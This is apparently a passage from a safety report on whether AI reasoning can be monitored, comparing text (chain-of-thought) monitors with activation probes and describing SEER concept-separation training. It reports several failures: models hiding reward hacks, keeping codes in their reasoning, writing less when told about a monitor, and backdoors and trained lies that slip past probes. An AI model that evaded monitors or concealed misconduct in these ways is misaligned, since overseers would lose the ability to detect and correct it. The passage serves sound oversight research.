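The numbers can improve in two ways. The model may keep cheating but say so, which the paper calls revelation, or it may switch to an approach it can describe openly, which the paper calls replacement. Either would be welcome, but only revelation makes existing misconduct easier to see.

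The method's main weakness is that it uses the model itself to measure how informative the reasoning is. If the model already signals its plan through its choice of a harmless opening phrase, that phrase will earn a high reward because the model can use it to predict the output. The penalty on changed meanings discourages new codes, but it would tend to preserve a code the model already uses.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEER*, apply a similar idea to activations. They choose a layer and a token position, take pairs of examples from several concepts, such as bias and violence, and scale each activation to length 1. Training then pulls examples of the same concept together and pushes different concepts apart:

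L = −average of ln[exp(z_k·z′_k/σ) / Σ_j exp(z_k·z′_j/σ)]

z_k and z′_k are two examples of concept k, the sum runs over the sampled concepts, and σ controls how strongly training separates the concepts. With two concepts and σ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.6 within a concept and 0.5 between concepts gives a loss of 0.31. Raising the similarity within the concept to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.02. A second term keeps the model's general abilities and outputs close to those of the original model.

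The results were strong but uneven:

| Model and data | Distance between concepts, before and after | Angle between concepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 12.1 → 42.5 | 29.5° → 74.3° |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 161.3 → 278.6 | 68.9° → 76.1° |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 121.7 → 249.3 | 65.2° → 25.8° |

On mathematics, the distance between the concepts in Qwen2.5-7B grew, but the angle between them shrank. On the safety data, both the distance and the angle grew in both models, which should make the concepts easier to separate with a simple probe.

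Chen and colleagues also use a mathematical bound to argue that tighter, better separated clusters help a classifier on new examples. The bound applies only if those examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of deception. Separating concepts also doesn't ensure that the model uses the separated signal when it decides what to do. Because the method trains the activations directly, a developer who used it could no longer treat them as evidence unaffected by training.

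The May report found similar doubts about such training in general. Many of the experts thought it could become a central part of oversight with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether its effects would carry over to real use. A model that can tell when it is being trained might be open only during training.

### Written and internal handoffs compared

| Why a monitor misses misconduct | Written handoffs | Internal handoffs |
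|---|---|---|
| The computation bypasses it | GPT-6 Astra solved hard problems when tested without written working. | Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked line lengths outside its workspace, without instruction. |
| The form is unfamiliar | Text monitors missed many harmful requests with indirect wording. | Probes missed a planted backdoor in Gaperon-8B and trained lies in Qwen models. |
| The model shapes what appears | Recent models omitted content on request, and OpenAI's agents wrote less when told about a monitor. | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had partial control of its workspace on request. |
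| Training rewarded going unflagged | A Gemini model trained on its reasoning mentioned fewer of its reward hacks. | Models trained against activation monitors learned to avoid them. |

Internal monitors have the clearest advantage over text monitors when a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, because the computation still has to pass through the model's layers. For example, Goodfire's probes caught reward hacks that chain-of-thought monitors missed. Text monitors probably handle unfamiliar cases better, because they can draw on broader knowledge. It currently seems harder for a model to deliberately control its internal activity than its text, though far fewer tests have measured internal control. Training pressure can undermine monitoring at both kinds of handoff.

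AISI judges that internal methods are not ready to replace visible reasoning. The May report calls them "a promising backstop" and notes that companies have begun to use simple probes in production, but considers the more advanced methods too immature for broad safety-critical use. In December, AISI still found that other methods could not fully replace visible reasoning. It considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.
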